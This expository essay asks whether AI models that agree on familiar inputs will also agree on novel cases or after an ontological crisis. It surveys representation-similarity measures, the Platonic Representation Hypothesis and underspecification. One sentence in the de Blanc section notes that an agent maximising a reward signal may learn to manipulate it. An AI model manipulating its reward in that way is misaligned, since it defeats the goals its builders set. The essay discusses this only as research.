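# Whether agreement between AI models on familiar inputs predicts agreement on novel cases

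## The question and why it matters for ontological crises

In AI research, convergence is the tendency of separately trained models to become more alike as they grow more capable. Two image classifiers from different companies will put the same label on most ordinary photographs. Their internal activations, the numbers each network computes between input and answer, often show similar patterns too. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, find this encouraging because concepts that different models share may reflect the world rather than the quirks of any one model. Such concepts might then remain valid when a model's whole understanding of the world changes. An ontological crisis is a change so deep that the old concepts no longer fit. Whether agreement on ordinary data supports the researchers' hope depends largely on how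 much the new case differs from the data on which the models already agree.

### Models, training data and ontologies

A trained model is a mathematical function whose parameters, or adjustable numbers, were set by repeated correction on many examples. Developers draw these examples from a training distribution, which is a range of inputs and how often each occurs. Suppose the developers of a model that labels road scenes photographed Californian roads by day. In its training distribution, sunlit motorways are common, snow is rare, and streets covered in volcanic ash never occur. Inputs from the training distribution are called familiar, or in-distribution. If the model is then used in a car driving through Norway in January, its inputs no longer match the training distribution. This difference is called a distribution shift, and the Norwegian scenes are called shifted, or out-of-distribution.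 Developers usually measure accuracy on held-out examples, which were not used in training but come from the same distribution, so a high score is direct evidence only of how well the model labels Californian roads by day.

Snow changes the images, but the scene still contains roads, cars and pedestrians. A deeper change affects the categories used to describe the scene. An ontology is the set of entities and categories an agent or model uses to describe the world, such as tables and chairs, atoms, or quantum fields. One agent can hold several ontologies at once, as people do.

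A neural network has no written list of its categories. The forum post *deconfusing ontology in ai alignment* distinguishes two problems that result. Ontology identification is the problem of extracting the network's ontology, and ontology mismatch is the problem of translating human concepts and values into it. The post also doubts that ontologies are a useful way to describe artificial minds, since it finds no compelling reason to expect networks to develop them. If that doubt is sound, the phrase "the model's concepts" is imprecise, and we can compare models only by their behaviour.

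### De Blanc's definition

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an agent whose goal is a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every state of the world as the agent's ontology describes it. A more capable agent will sometimes replace its ontology with a better one. It then faces a crisis, because its original goal "may not be well-defined with respect to its new ontology", and it cannot plan until the goal is defined in the new ontology.

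De Blanc's example is an agent taught classical physics, whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum ontology, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all. This better world model lacks the terms the programmers used to write the goal. Human physicists kept the concept of temperature through this change, but they had to redefine it. A box of pure radiation has a temperature but contains no atoms, so the old definition does not apply to it.

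One way to avoid an ontological crisis is to define the goal over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when its ontology changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, does this by maximising the values it receives on a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because builders care about the environment, and a reward signal is a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate.

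De Blanc proposes translating the new ontology into the old one. Let U be the utility function on the old ontology O₀, and let φ map each state of the new ontology O₁ to a probability distribution over old states. Then U∘φ, which translates a state and then evaluates it, is a utility function on the new ontology. To find φ, de Blanc searches for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model simulate the other. Translating a new state into the old ontology, predicting the result of an action there and translating back should give nearly the same result as predicting directly in the new ontology. The same should hold in reverse, and the two models' predictions of sensor readings should also agree.

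He tried this on a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells, can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and aims to stand at the right end. It then discovers that there are five cells. The best map from ten runs of the search matched each end to the corresponding end and split the new middle cell almost evenly, 0.503 to 0.496, between the two old inner cells. The translated goal matched intuition, with value 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. But the right end has its own sensor reading, while the inner cells share one. Had the goal been to stand in the old third cell, the same map would have given full value to the new fourth cell and about half to the middle one. Even in this toy case, a concept loses precision in translation if no distinct observation identifies it.

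De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is not computationally tractable for large ontologies. He also assumes that the two ontologies will resemble each other because both model the same reality, and are therefore "similar to that reality, and thus similar to each other". People who hope that AI models will converge assume much the same thing about two separate models, rather than about one agent's old and new ontologies.

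### Why past agreement does not entail future agreement

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that two hypotheses can fit every past observation and still disagree about new cases. His example, perhaps his most famous contribution (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Nelson Goodman*, 2014), uses an invented predicate, "grue". In the course notes *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, an object is grue if it was observed before now and is green, or was not observed before now and is blue. If the thousand emeralds observed so far are all green, they fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well.

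If one model follows the green rule and another follows the grue rule, their output agreement (the share of inputs on which they give the same answer) is 100 per cent over every emerald so far and zero on the next one. So agreement on past inputs, however many, does not logically entail agreement on new ones. Machine learning has a similar practical problem called underspecification, in which a training procedure can return many models that are equally accurate on held-out familiar data but behave differently elsewhere.

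Goodman's lesson was that induction must distinguish predicates that project to new cases, such as "green", from those that do not. For trained models, the corresponding question is whether separate training runs favour the same projections, and whether they still do so on inputs far from the training data. Agreement on familiar inputs may still be evidence of agreement on novel ones. An observation E supports a hypothesis H to the extent that E is more probable if H is true than if H is false. Observing E multiplies the odds on H by the ratio P(E | H) / P(E | not H).

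Agreement between models on familiar inputs is strong evidence that their concepts would survive an ontological crisis only if models with fragile concepts would probably disagree on those inputs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models trained on much the same data would agree with probability 0.95 if their concepts would survive and 0.90 if they would not. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, so seeing the models agree would raise the probability that their concepts would survive from 50% to only about 51%.

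### The inference in four premises

The hopeful inference runs as follows.

1. Capable models agree on familiar inputs, both in their answers and in their internal activations.
2. Models that agree on familiar inputs also agree on shifted inputs.
3. They agree even on inputs unlike anything in training.
4. They agree when the world model itself changes.

Conclusion: convergence is evidence that the models' concepts would survive an ontological crisis.

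For the road models, the four premises correspond to a Californian motorway, the same kind of road under snow, a street buried in ash, and a new world model that describes traffic as flows of mass and momentum. A rule such as "keep clear of pedestrians" is still usable in the snow, but its key term is missing from the new world model, which has no category for a pedestrian. Researchers can test the first two premises directly with existing models and data, while support for the fourth has to come mostly from theory and small constructed examples.

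Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion does not follow, because models could go through the same change and agree with one another afterward, yet all have lost the old concept. Eighteenth-century chemists widely agreed about phlogiston, the substance that burning was supposed to release. Their successors broadly agreed about oxygen and had abandoned phlogiston. Comparing models with one another at a given moment does not show whether each model's later concept continues its earlier one.

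### Who draws hope from convergence

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), the alignment researcher John Wentworth set out the hypothesis that the physical world permits compact summaries, that people use these summaries as concepts, and that a wide variety of learning systems will arrive at roughly the same ones. If true, he wrote, it "would dramatically simplify AI and AI alignment in particular". He reasoned that people care about trees, cars and other people, and not directly about quantum states. The things people care about are latent variables, quantities that a mind or model uses to explain its observations without observing them directly. If an AI system learns the same latent variables, its designers can use them to specify human values.

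Wentworth treated convergence between learners as one of the hypothesis's three sub-claims, separate from the claim that the shared concepts are human ones. He said that the tools for testing the hypothesis did not yet exist. In his later work on natural latents, he looks for mathematical conditions under which a concept translates between ontologies. In *Alignment By Default*, he put the chance that AI on its current trajectory turns out aligned at about 10 per cent.

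The idea reached a wider public when Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in *Position*, suggesting that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), a news article from the Swiss technical university EPFL, reports that this gave some people hope for AI systems that would be easier to compare, combine or align. However, EPFL's own researchers found agreement in local neighbourhoods of concepts rather than in the overall geometry, though Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) hold in *From Plato to Aristotle* that global convergence remains an open question.

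In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth explains what is at stake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, expects advanced systems to think in concepts alien to people. If he is right, Wentworth argues, nobody could faithfully convey an instruction to such a system. A system built to keep humans around would preserve whatever fitted its own category "human", and that might not include anything people would recognise as human. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky's view a weight of perhaps 10 to 20 per cent.

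One commenter on the essay expects concepts to overlap most when they are purely predictive, such as those about electrons, less when they concern action, and least when they depend on the thinker's own workings. The last group includes "easy to understand" but not "apple", and the commenter places human values largely in it. If this is right, agreement about photographs of apples tests the concepts that were most likely to match anyway. Another commenter objects that a system with a wholly incommensurable ontology could not use human science and would have to rebuild it by slow experiment. This is a reasonable limit on how alien a capable system trained on human text can be, but the shared concepts might still change as the system learns more.

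### Doubts about the hopeful reading

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that convergence is real but compares it to convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes because both had to swim fast, but that shape also depends on having a backbone, and squid, which lack one, took a different form. Concepts may likewise match only while learners share data, architecture and training pressures. In the essay's example, an image classifier agrees with people about ordinary apples, but once someone adds a faint, optimised pattern of noise, it labels the image "toaster" while people still see an apple. The author's larger worry is that a language model's concept of goodness could overlap with the human one in most respects but diverge under strong optimisation.

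In a 2026 forum essay, a writer with a background in the philosophy of physics goes further and calls the alignment conclusions premature. The simplest argument is that current models may agree because their data has a common source. They learn from photographs that people chose to take and text that people chose to write, mostly about objects of human size. Pooling every available dataset would widen the sample, but all of it would still come through human instruments and choices about what to record.

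The essay's more distinctive argument concerns the fourth premise. The essay describes physics as a patchwork of theories for different scales, often with abrupt transitions between them. For example, as the speed of light goes to infinity in the equations of general relativity, the single structure that measures both space and time splits into two. To make even this limit precise, physicists had to recast Newton's theory in a geometric form that Newton never used. A learner that moved between such theories would have no guarantee that its concepts would translate smoothly.

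This is an argument by analogy, and a concept can survive a messy translation, as temperature did. Still, the argument removes the presumption that a better world model will contain the old one's concepts in recognisable form. The essay also grants that systems trained on human data do converge and that this is useful, but it attributes the convergence to how developers now train models, which they could change.

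### Agreeing with one another and being right

Agreement between models is different from accuracy. High accuracy forces some agreement, because two classifiers that are each correct on 95 per cent of the same inputs must give the same answer on at least 90 per cent of them. But models can also agree on wrong answers. For example, two models that both learned the grue rule would predict that every future emerald is blue, and both would be wrong about every green one.

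Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, make the same distinction for internal representations. They defend the claim that models trained on text, images, sound and brain signals share a common structure, but they separate it from four other claims: that the shared structure is growing, that it is accurate, that its accuracy is increasing, and that it captures the fundamental structure of reality. Each of these presupposes the shared structure, but the shared structure implies none of them. For example, the learned representation of the word "dragon" lies near those of the words for "serpent" and "monster" in both English and Portuguese. The two languages' models agree closely even though dragons don't exist. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the related objection that some of the measured alignment may be spurious correlation.

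The hope about ontological crises depends on a claim that Ramidi and Scharp do not list, which is that the shared structure persists when a model learns something that overturns its picture of the world. Accuracy today does not guarantee this, since the classical physicist's agent measured temperature well before its ontology changed. Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement, because when two models give different answers to a question with one correct answer, an observer can know that at least one is wrong without knowing the answer.

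## How agreement between models is measured, and how far models agree

Premise 1 claims both that capable models give the same answers to familiar inputs and that their internal activations are alike. Researchers measure answers and activations separately, and two models can score high on one measure of similarity and low on the other.

### Agreement in answers

Output agreement, the share of matching answers, rises with accuracy even if two models have nothing else in common. To find out whether they are alike in any further way, researchers compare the observed agreement with what they would expect from two models of the same accuracy whose errors were independent. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that dates from 1960, expresses the comparison as one number:

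κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

Here p_obs is the observed agreement and p_exp is the agreement expected from independent errors. Kappa is 1 when the models always agree, 0 when they agree as often as independent models would, and negative when they agree less often. Vision researchers often apply kappa to whether each answer is right or wrong and call the result error consistency, a method that goes back to *Beyond accuracy* (2020).

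Suppose two models answer yes or no to whether a road scene contains a pedestrian, and each is right on 90% of Californian scenes. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% of scenes (0.9 × 0.9) and both wrong on 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree on 82%. If they agree on 94%, kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.67. In Norwegian snow, each model's accuracy drops to 60% and their agreement drops to 76%. Independent errors would produce 52% agreement, so kappa is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.50.

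| Accuracy of each model | Agreement expected from independent errors | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 94% | 0.67 |
| 60% | 52% | 84% | 0.67 |
| 60% | 52% | 76% | 0.50 |

The middle row shows that agreement would have dropped from 94% to 84% if only accuracy had changed. So of the 18 points of agreement that the models lost in the snow, 10 reflect lower accuracy and 8 reflect errors that became less alike.

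Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, for two equally accurate classifiers, kappa equals the share of answers one would have to copy from the other to produce their observed agreement, if it answered independently the rest of the time. For example, a road model that copied two thirds of its answers from its twin and answered the rest independently would agree with it on 94% of Californian scenes.

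Kappa also has limits. With more than two possible answers, error consistency and output agreement can differ. If one model labels a tram "bus" and another labels it "train", both are wrong, so the picture adds to their error consistency but not to their output agreement. Kappa also depends on how accurate the models are. *Beyond accuracy* says that it "corrects for accuracy but is not independent from it". Unequal accuracy limits how high kappa can be. A model that is right 95% of the time and one that is right 60% of the time can reach at most about 0.15, however similar they are otherwise. If exactly one model is perfect, kappa is 0, and if both are perfect, it is undefined.

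The estimates are also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval still spanned about 0.2 after 400 trials, and when they reanalysed published benchmarks, many differences between vision models were not statistically significant. The problem is worst on familiar inputs, where good models make few errors. A model with 98% accuracy makes only about eight errors on 400 pictures, so kappa depends on how many of those errors the two models share. It is therefore hard to tell from familiar data whether two accurate models are alike in anything except their accuracy.

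Harder images produce more errors to compare. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of images meant to lie outside the training distribution of vision models trained on web data, compares models with people. Error consistency between them ranged from 0.15 to 0.45, which means the models' mistakes overlapped with human mistakes more than chance would produce, but most of the models' error pattern was not shared with people.

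### Comparing internal representations

A model's representation of an input is the list of activations that the input produces, usually in one layer. To compare two models' representations, researchers compare the relations among inputs within each model. For example, if one model's activations for a tram are close to its activations for a bus and far from those for a tulip, they check whether the same is true in the other model. They cannot compare the lists number by number, because a neuron in one network has no counterpart in the other and the lists may differ in length.

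Centred kernel alignment (CKA) does this for all pairs of inputs at once. For model A, build a table K_A whose entry in row i and column j is the inner product of the activations for inputs i and j, a number that is large when the two inputs produce similar activations. Subtracting the average activation beforehand gives the centred table K̄_A. Do the same for model B. Then

CKA(A, B) = ⟨K̄_A, K̄_B⟩ / (‖K̄_A‖ ‖K̄_B‖)

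The numerator of CKA is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two models' tables, and the denominator removes the effect of each table's overall size. The result lies between 0 and 1, and rotating one model's activation space or multiplying all its activations by a constant does not change it. CKA is a global measure, so broad contrasts in the data, such as animals against vehicles, tend to dominate it.

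Mutual nearest neighbours is a local measure. For each input i, find the k inputs whose activations are closest to it in model A, and do the same in model B. The score is the average overlap between the two sets:

mKNN(A, B) = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

With k = 10, if three of the tram's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, the tram contributes 0.3. This value depends only on which neighbours the models share, regardless of distance.

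Both measures need a chosen set of inputs, and the score depends on that set as well as on the models. The same two networks might score 0.9 on street scenes and 0.2 on X-rays, and neither score would be their true similarity. The size of the set matters too. In a set of a thousand assorted pictures, a tram's nearest neighbour might be a ship because the set contains nothing closer.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

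In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the best-known claim based on such measures. They expect networks to converge on a shared model of reality even when trained with different objectives and on different kinds of data, such as images and text. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows on a wall. In this analogy, training data are the shadows, and the hypothesis is that models increasingly recover the reality behind them.

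Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with varied architectures, objectives and training data. They measured mutual nearest neighbours on Places-365, a collection of scene photographs, and grouped the models by how many tasks they could solve in a separate benchmark. The models that solved more tasks had more similar representations, while weak models differed from one another in many ways. The researchers also compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its neighbourhoods of captions matched the vision models' neighbourhoods of images.

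They suggest three causes. First, a representation that serves many tasks must satisfy many constraints, so fewer candidates remain. Second, larger models are more likely to be able to express and find the best representation. Third, they expect neural networks' bias towards simple solutions to strengthen with size.

They also derive convergence mathematically in an idealised world. The world is a sequence of discrete events, and each kind of data, such as pixels or words, records every event through a one-to-one function. A contrastive learner is trained to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. At its optimum, its representation f satisfies

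⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that observations a and b occur close together. The logarithm, known as pointwise mutual information, is high for bread and butter and low for bread and volcanoes. One-to-one functions preserve probabilities, so a learner trained on images and a learner trained on text end up with the same table of similarities. Huh and colleagues tried a version of this with colours. The colours that occur near each other in photographs, and the ways people use colour words in text, each led to roughly the layout of human colour perception.

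In this derivation, the learners converge on a record of which events tend to occur together. This is weaker than a shared understanding of why they occur together, and it covers only the kinds of events the learners have observed.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their case. The similarity between language and vision models reached only 0.16 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and they leave open whether the gap is noise or a sign of major differences. Their mathematical argument strictly holds only for one-to-one observations, but a caption cannot contain everything a person sees during a total solar eclipse, and a picture cannot quite convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". More detailed captions increased the alignment in their test. They have not seen the same convergence in robotics, and they expect that systems built for a single purpose may find shortcuts detached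 from reality. They add that researchers' wish to build human-like systems may push models towards human-like representations.

Critics have focused on the word "reality". *The Concept of Representation in ML* allows that models may come to share the statistics of whatever generates their observations, but rejects the inference that this convergence points to a single underlying reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that representations align overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what they are converging to.

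### Corrections to the evidence

Some of the reported convergence was an artefact of model size. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways in which size inflates the scores. One is through width, the number of neurons in a layer. CKA is above zero even when two models' activations are random and unrelated, and this baseline grows with the ratio of neurons to inputs, which ran from 0.19 to 8 in the models examined. Mutual nearest neighbours is much less vulnerable because its chance level doesn't depend on width. For k neighbours among n inputs, that level is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

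The other source of inflation is depth. Researchers usually do not know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every pair and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, and two 48-layer models have 2,304. The best score arising by chance tends to be higher when there are more pairs.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They reassign the captions to the wrong images at random, so that any remaining similarity is accidental, and repeat the entire procedure, including the search for the best layers. From many shuffles they find a threshold τ that accidental scores exceed only about 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

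s_cal = (s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20.

They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. When alignment was measured by mutual nearest neighbours instead, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Agreement on the distances between neighbours disappeared after the correction. They therefore propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the geometry as a whole. They call it a refinement of the Platonic version, because models with the same geometry would necessarily have the same neighbourhoods.

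The overlap between two models' nearest neighbours also depends on the size of the collection. Ten neighbours among 1,024 images are the nearest 1%, which for a picture of a car might include any vehicle. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million. With so many candidates, a vision model may match a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one that names the same make of car. The overlap for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. It stayed stable only if the number of neighbours grew with the collection, which kept the test at the coarse level of the nearest 1%.

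Under the same enlargement, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models agreed much more, keeping scores between 0.35 and 0.62. In another test, on captions of ImageNet photographs, six language models from different families ordered the captions within a category in almost the same way, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. So models that handle the same kind of data share fine structure. This is the best support for the internal half of premise 1, but these models also have the most similar data and designs, which makes it harder to attribute their agreement to the world.

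Koepke and colleagues also used 55 language models to check whether the 2024 trend had continued. It did not continue on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, where the line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' alignment with vision less accurately than the newer models' average did. It partly continued on benchmarks closer to plain text prediction. They held the vision side fixed, so stronger vision models might still raise the limit on alignment.

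In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (September 2026) objected to the contrast between local and global structure because CKA and mutual nearest neighbours differ in more than scale. CKA also depends on numerical similarities, while the neighbour measure depends only on which inputs are neighbours. To separate the two differences, they built a global measure that ignores distances. They computed each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all inputs, and counted the links each pair of models' trees had in common. All 204 pairs shared more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally grew with capability.

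They then weighted the credit for shared links and shared neighbours by how closely the distances matched. When a 1% mismatch in distance removed almost two thirds of the credit, the local score fell to 5.8% of its original value and the global score to 5.5%. Any stricter test would lower the scores, so the drop alone proves little. But the scores also rose less with capability as the test became stricter, which suggests that larger models are not converging on the same distances.

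In the latest contribution, from October 2026, Shi and colleagues cast doubt on some of these corrections by arguing that the studies conflict largely because their tests differ in strength. Two models that agree on all distances between inputs must also agree on the order of those distances, and therefore on every neighbourhood, but they can agree on neighbourhoods without agreeing on distances. The main evidence for the Platonic hypothesis concerns one of the weakest kinds of agreement, although the hypothesis itself is about the strongest.

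They also report a flaw in calibrating the best match over all layers. The chance level of that match can rise with model size, so the correction lowers larger models' scores more. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, it changed a trend of 0.68 to one of −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend kept its original direction. In the spanning trees, about 88% of the links that two models share join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the supposedly global measure mostly repeats a local one.

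Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse in agreement in the 15-million-image test at least partly to scale, since a fixed number of neighbours covers shorter distances as a collection grows. That is true, but agreement between pairs of vision models and between pairs of language models did not collapse under the same change of scale. Between models of different kinds of data, the well-supported finding is that they share a coarse grouping of inputs. This may be enough for a concept such as "vehicle", but it gives much less support to a concept whose boundary depends on fine distinctions.

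### Shared reality or shared circumstances

Even when agreement is genuine, its cause affects what to expect in a new case. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll called the part of the world that an organism can perceive and act on its *Umwelt*. A bee's includes ultraviolet light but not red. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to neural networks, whose *Umwelt* depends on their architecture, training data and objective. On this account, two systems have similar representations to the extent that they developed under similar constraints, and systems do not all converge on a single best representation.

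Under the hypothesis that all systems are approaching one optimum, their remaining differences should be errors that fade as the systems improve. Bosch and colleagues instead expect the differences to be systematic. They point out that many vision networks recognise objects by texture where people rely more on shape, and that better performance does not always make a network's representations more like the brain's. They accept that some representations may be universal, since sight, touch and echolocation can all reveal a solid obstacle.

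Present differences cannot settle what would happen with unlimited data and capacity, and a defender of the Platonic view can always say that current systems are still converging. Bosch and colleagues lean towards thinking that systematic differences would remain, but treat the question as theoretical.

*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested agreement between world models, which predict how an environment will change after an action. The researchers trained predictors of the same design on top of different frozen vision networks, in five simulated environments that included a maze, a pushing task and a rope. During training, several predictors became more like a reference predictor in most of the environments, although their vision networks had learned in very different ways. Similarity between the vision networks does not fully explain this,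 because the first round of training usually made the predictors less similar before later rounds made them more similar again. For several pairs, the researchers could join layers from two predictors with a small adapter and still plan successfully.

All the predictors that converged used vision transformers. One predictor used ResNet, an older convolutional design, and stayed dissimilar throughout. Poor performance alone does not explain the gap. The ResNet predictor succeeded in only 26% of pushing trials, against 90% for the reference, but in the maze it succeeded in 76%, slightly more than three of the transformer-based predictors, and its representations were still the least similar to the reference. A single small convolutional network is weak evidence about architecture in general, but the result fits the *Umwelt* hypothesis better than the Platonic one.

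### From one dataset to another

Most of the studies so far measured similarity on a single collection of inputs. For the argument about novel cases, it matters whether two models that are similar on one collection are also similar on others. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, tested this with 64 vision models and 23 datasets, ranging from everyday objects to flowers, aircraft and medical images. They computed the CKA of every pair of models on each dataset, then correlated the scores between datasets, two at a time.

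The average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. Pairs of models that were relatively similar on one dataset tended to be relatively similar on another, although a correlation of this size leaves more than 40% of the variation unexplained. The correlation also does not measure whether the similarity scores stay at the same level. If three pairs scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 on everyday photographs and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 on medical scans, the correlation would be perfect even though every pair was much less alike on the scans. Ciernik and colleagues found that the scores did shift from one dataset to another, and they conclude that pairwise similarities rarely transfer.

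The training objective had the largest effect on consistency, while architecture and model size mattered less. Self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, kept the most consistent pattern of similarities. Models trained to classify images into fixed categories were the least consistent, particularly when compared with models trained on images and text together. Ciernik and colleagues suspect that training on fixed categories shapes a model's representation around them, making it less suited to images outside those categories. They caution that some factors overlap, since only the image-text models had been trained on the largest datasets.

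Consistency was lowest for datasets with unusual visual structure. A dataset of photographs of aircraft types and two of medical images were consistent with almost none of the others. This roughly fits the concern that agreement on familiar inputs may not carry over to novel ones, though the study did not establish how familiar each dataset was to each model. Output agreement behaves more regularly under distribution shift, in a pattern known as agreement-on-the-line.

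The study also found that whether accurate models have similar representations depends on the dataset. On single-subject datasets such as flowers, models with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations, and no pair was both accurate and dissimilar. On ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs, many pairs were both. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that varied photographs contain enough context for several different strategies to work. If so, models that rely on different cues can all succeed on a broad, familiar dataset, but they might disagree on a new case where those cues point to different answers.

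### Similar representations with different answers

Adversarially robust models offer a way to test whether models with similar representations give similar answers. Developers train these models on images altered by faint, optimised noise, which can make a classifier mistake an apple for a toaster, so that small changes no longer affect the answer. Jones and colleagues proposed in 2022 that such models learn much the same representations whatever their architecture or starting weights.

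*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) confirmed part of this. On the full ImageNet dataset, more robust models had more similar representations by four different measures, but they gave the same answer to ordinary images less often. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, and on a 100-category subset of ImageNet, only one of the four measures showed a significant increase in similarity with robustness.

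Robust training usually lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary images. As in the worked example above, this could explain part of the decline in agreement, but not all of it. Klabunde and colleagues removed each robust model's final layer, which turns the representation into an answer, and trained a simple replacement on the same representation. The new versions were less accurate than the originals but agreed with one another more. Much of the disagreement therefore came from the original final layers, which classified similar representations differently.

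Similarity scores for the models' representations did not usefully predict these disagreements. Klabunde and colleagues compared the images on which two robust models agreed with those on which they disagreed. Three of the four similarity measures were higher for the images with disagreement. The fourth, based on ten nearest neighbours, was lower by less than one neighbour.

Agreement did rise with robustness on one kind of input. The researchers altered a random image until one model represented it almost the same way as a chosen target image, which introduces mainly the features that this model uses. More robust models increasingly gave the same answers to images made this way for another model, so they seem to rely on more of the same features. Two models can therefore extract many of the same features from an image and still disagree about ordinary photographs.

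### Similar answers with different representations

The inference in the other direction, from answers to representations, has a firmer basis in theory. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models that turn an input x into a vector f(x), compare it with a vector g(y) for each possible answer y, and assign probabilities by

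p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

where the sum runs over all possible answers y′. Many classifiers and language models have this form. Earlier mathematicians and computer scientists had shown that if two such models assign identical probabilities to every answer for every input, then their representations are the same up to an invertible linear transformation, f(x) = A f′(x). The result requires enough variety in the vectors to span the whole space.

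Real models never match exactly, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that a near match in output probabilities does not guarantee similar representations. They measure the difference between output probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. They start from a model in which the inputs for each answer form a cluster, and build a second model by rearranging the clusters together with their answer vectors. Then they lengthen the answer vectors, which makes both models more confident. In a simulation, this reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the correlation between the two models' representations stayed at about 0.001.

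The construction works because high confidence hides the differences between models. A model that gives "truck" a probability of 99.99% has only 0.01% to divide among all the other labels, so how it divides that remainder barely affects the divergence. The division depends on whether the model represents trucks as closer to ships or to horses. This difference would go unnoticed on ordinary photographs of trucks, but it could determine the model's answer for an amphibious vehicle.

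Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in practice when they repeatedly trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional representations. In one run the trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another between cars and horses, although the two models performed almost equally well. The divergence between the two models was about 1.1, which is not small, so this is evidence about models with equal performance more than about models with nearly identical outputs. Two dimensions also leave little room for clusters, and models in use have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

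A stricter measure of closeness does guarantee similar representations. It compares the logarithms of the probabilities, so differences among very unlikely answers also count. If two models are within ε of each other by this measure, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. The guarantee is informative only if 2Mε is below 1, so a representation with 1,000 dimensions would need ε below 0.0005. The CIFAR-10 models were too far apart for the guarantee to apply. In simpler simulations, wider networks were closer to each other in both outputs and representations, which fits the general pattern that larger models are more alike.

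Output agreement is a much coarser measure than any of these because it records only each model's most probable answer. Even the exact theorem applies only to inputs on which two models' probabilities match. If those probabilities matched perfectly on every familiar photograph, the models' representations of those photographs would be equivalent, but their representations of other inputs could still differ.

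## Underspecification: equally accurate models that differ under shift

Premise 2 is that models which agree on familiar inputs also agree on shifted ones. The main reason to doubt it is underspecification, the practical counterpart of Goodman's riddle about green and grue. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues found signs of it in every application they examined, including those that used photographs and hospital records.

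### Many models with the same score

A training procedure searches a class of functions F for one that makes small errors on the training distribution P. The expected error of a model f, also known as its risk, is

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

where x is an input drawn from P, y is its correct label, and ℓ is the penalty for the model's answer. Developers estimate the risk from held-out examples. For a small tolerance ε, the set of near-optimal models is

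F* = {f in F : R_P(f) ≤ R_min + ε}

where R_min is the lowest risk that any function in F achieves. A procedure is underspecified if it could return many members of F* that behave differently away from P. The equation x + y = 10 has the same defect on a small scale. It has many solutions, and nothing in it favours (3, 7) over (9, 1), which matters if a later task depends on x alone.

The members of F* have nearly equal scores on held-out familiar data by definition, so those scores cannot be used to rank them. Which member the procedure returns depends on other factors, often the random seed, which is the number that fixes the arbitrary choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.

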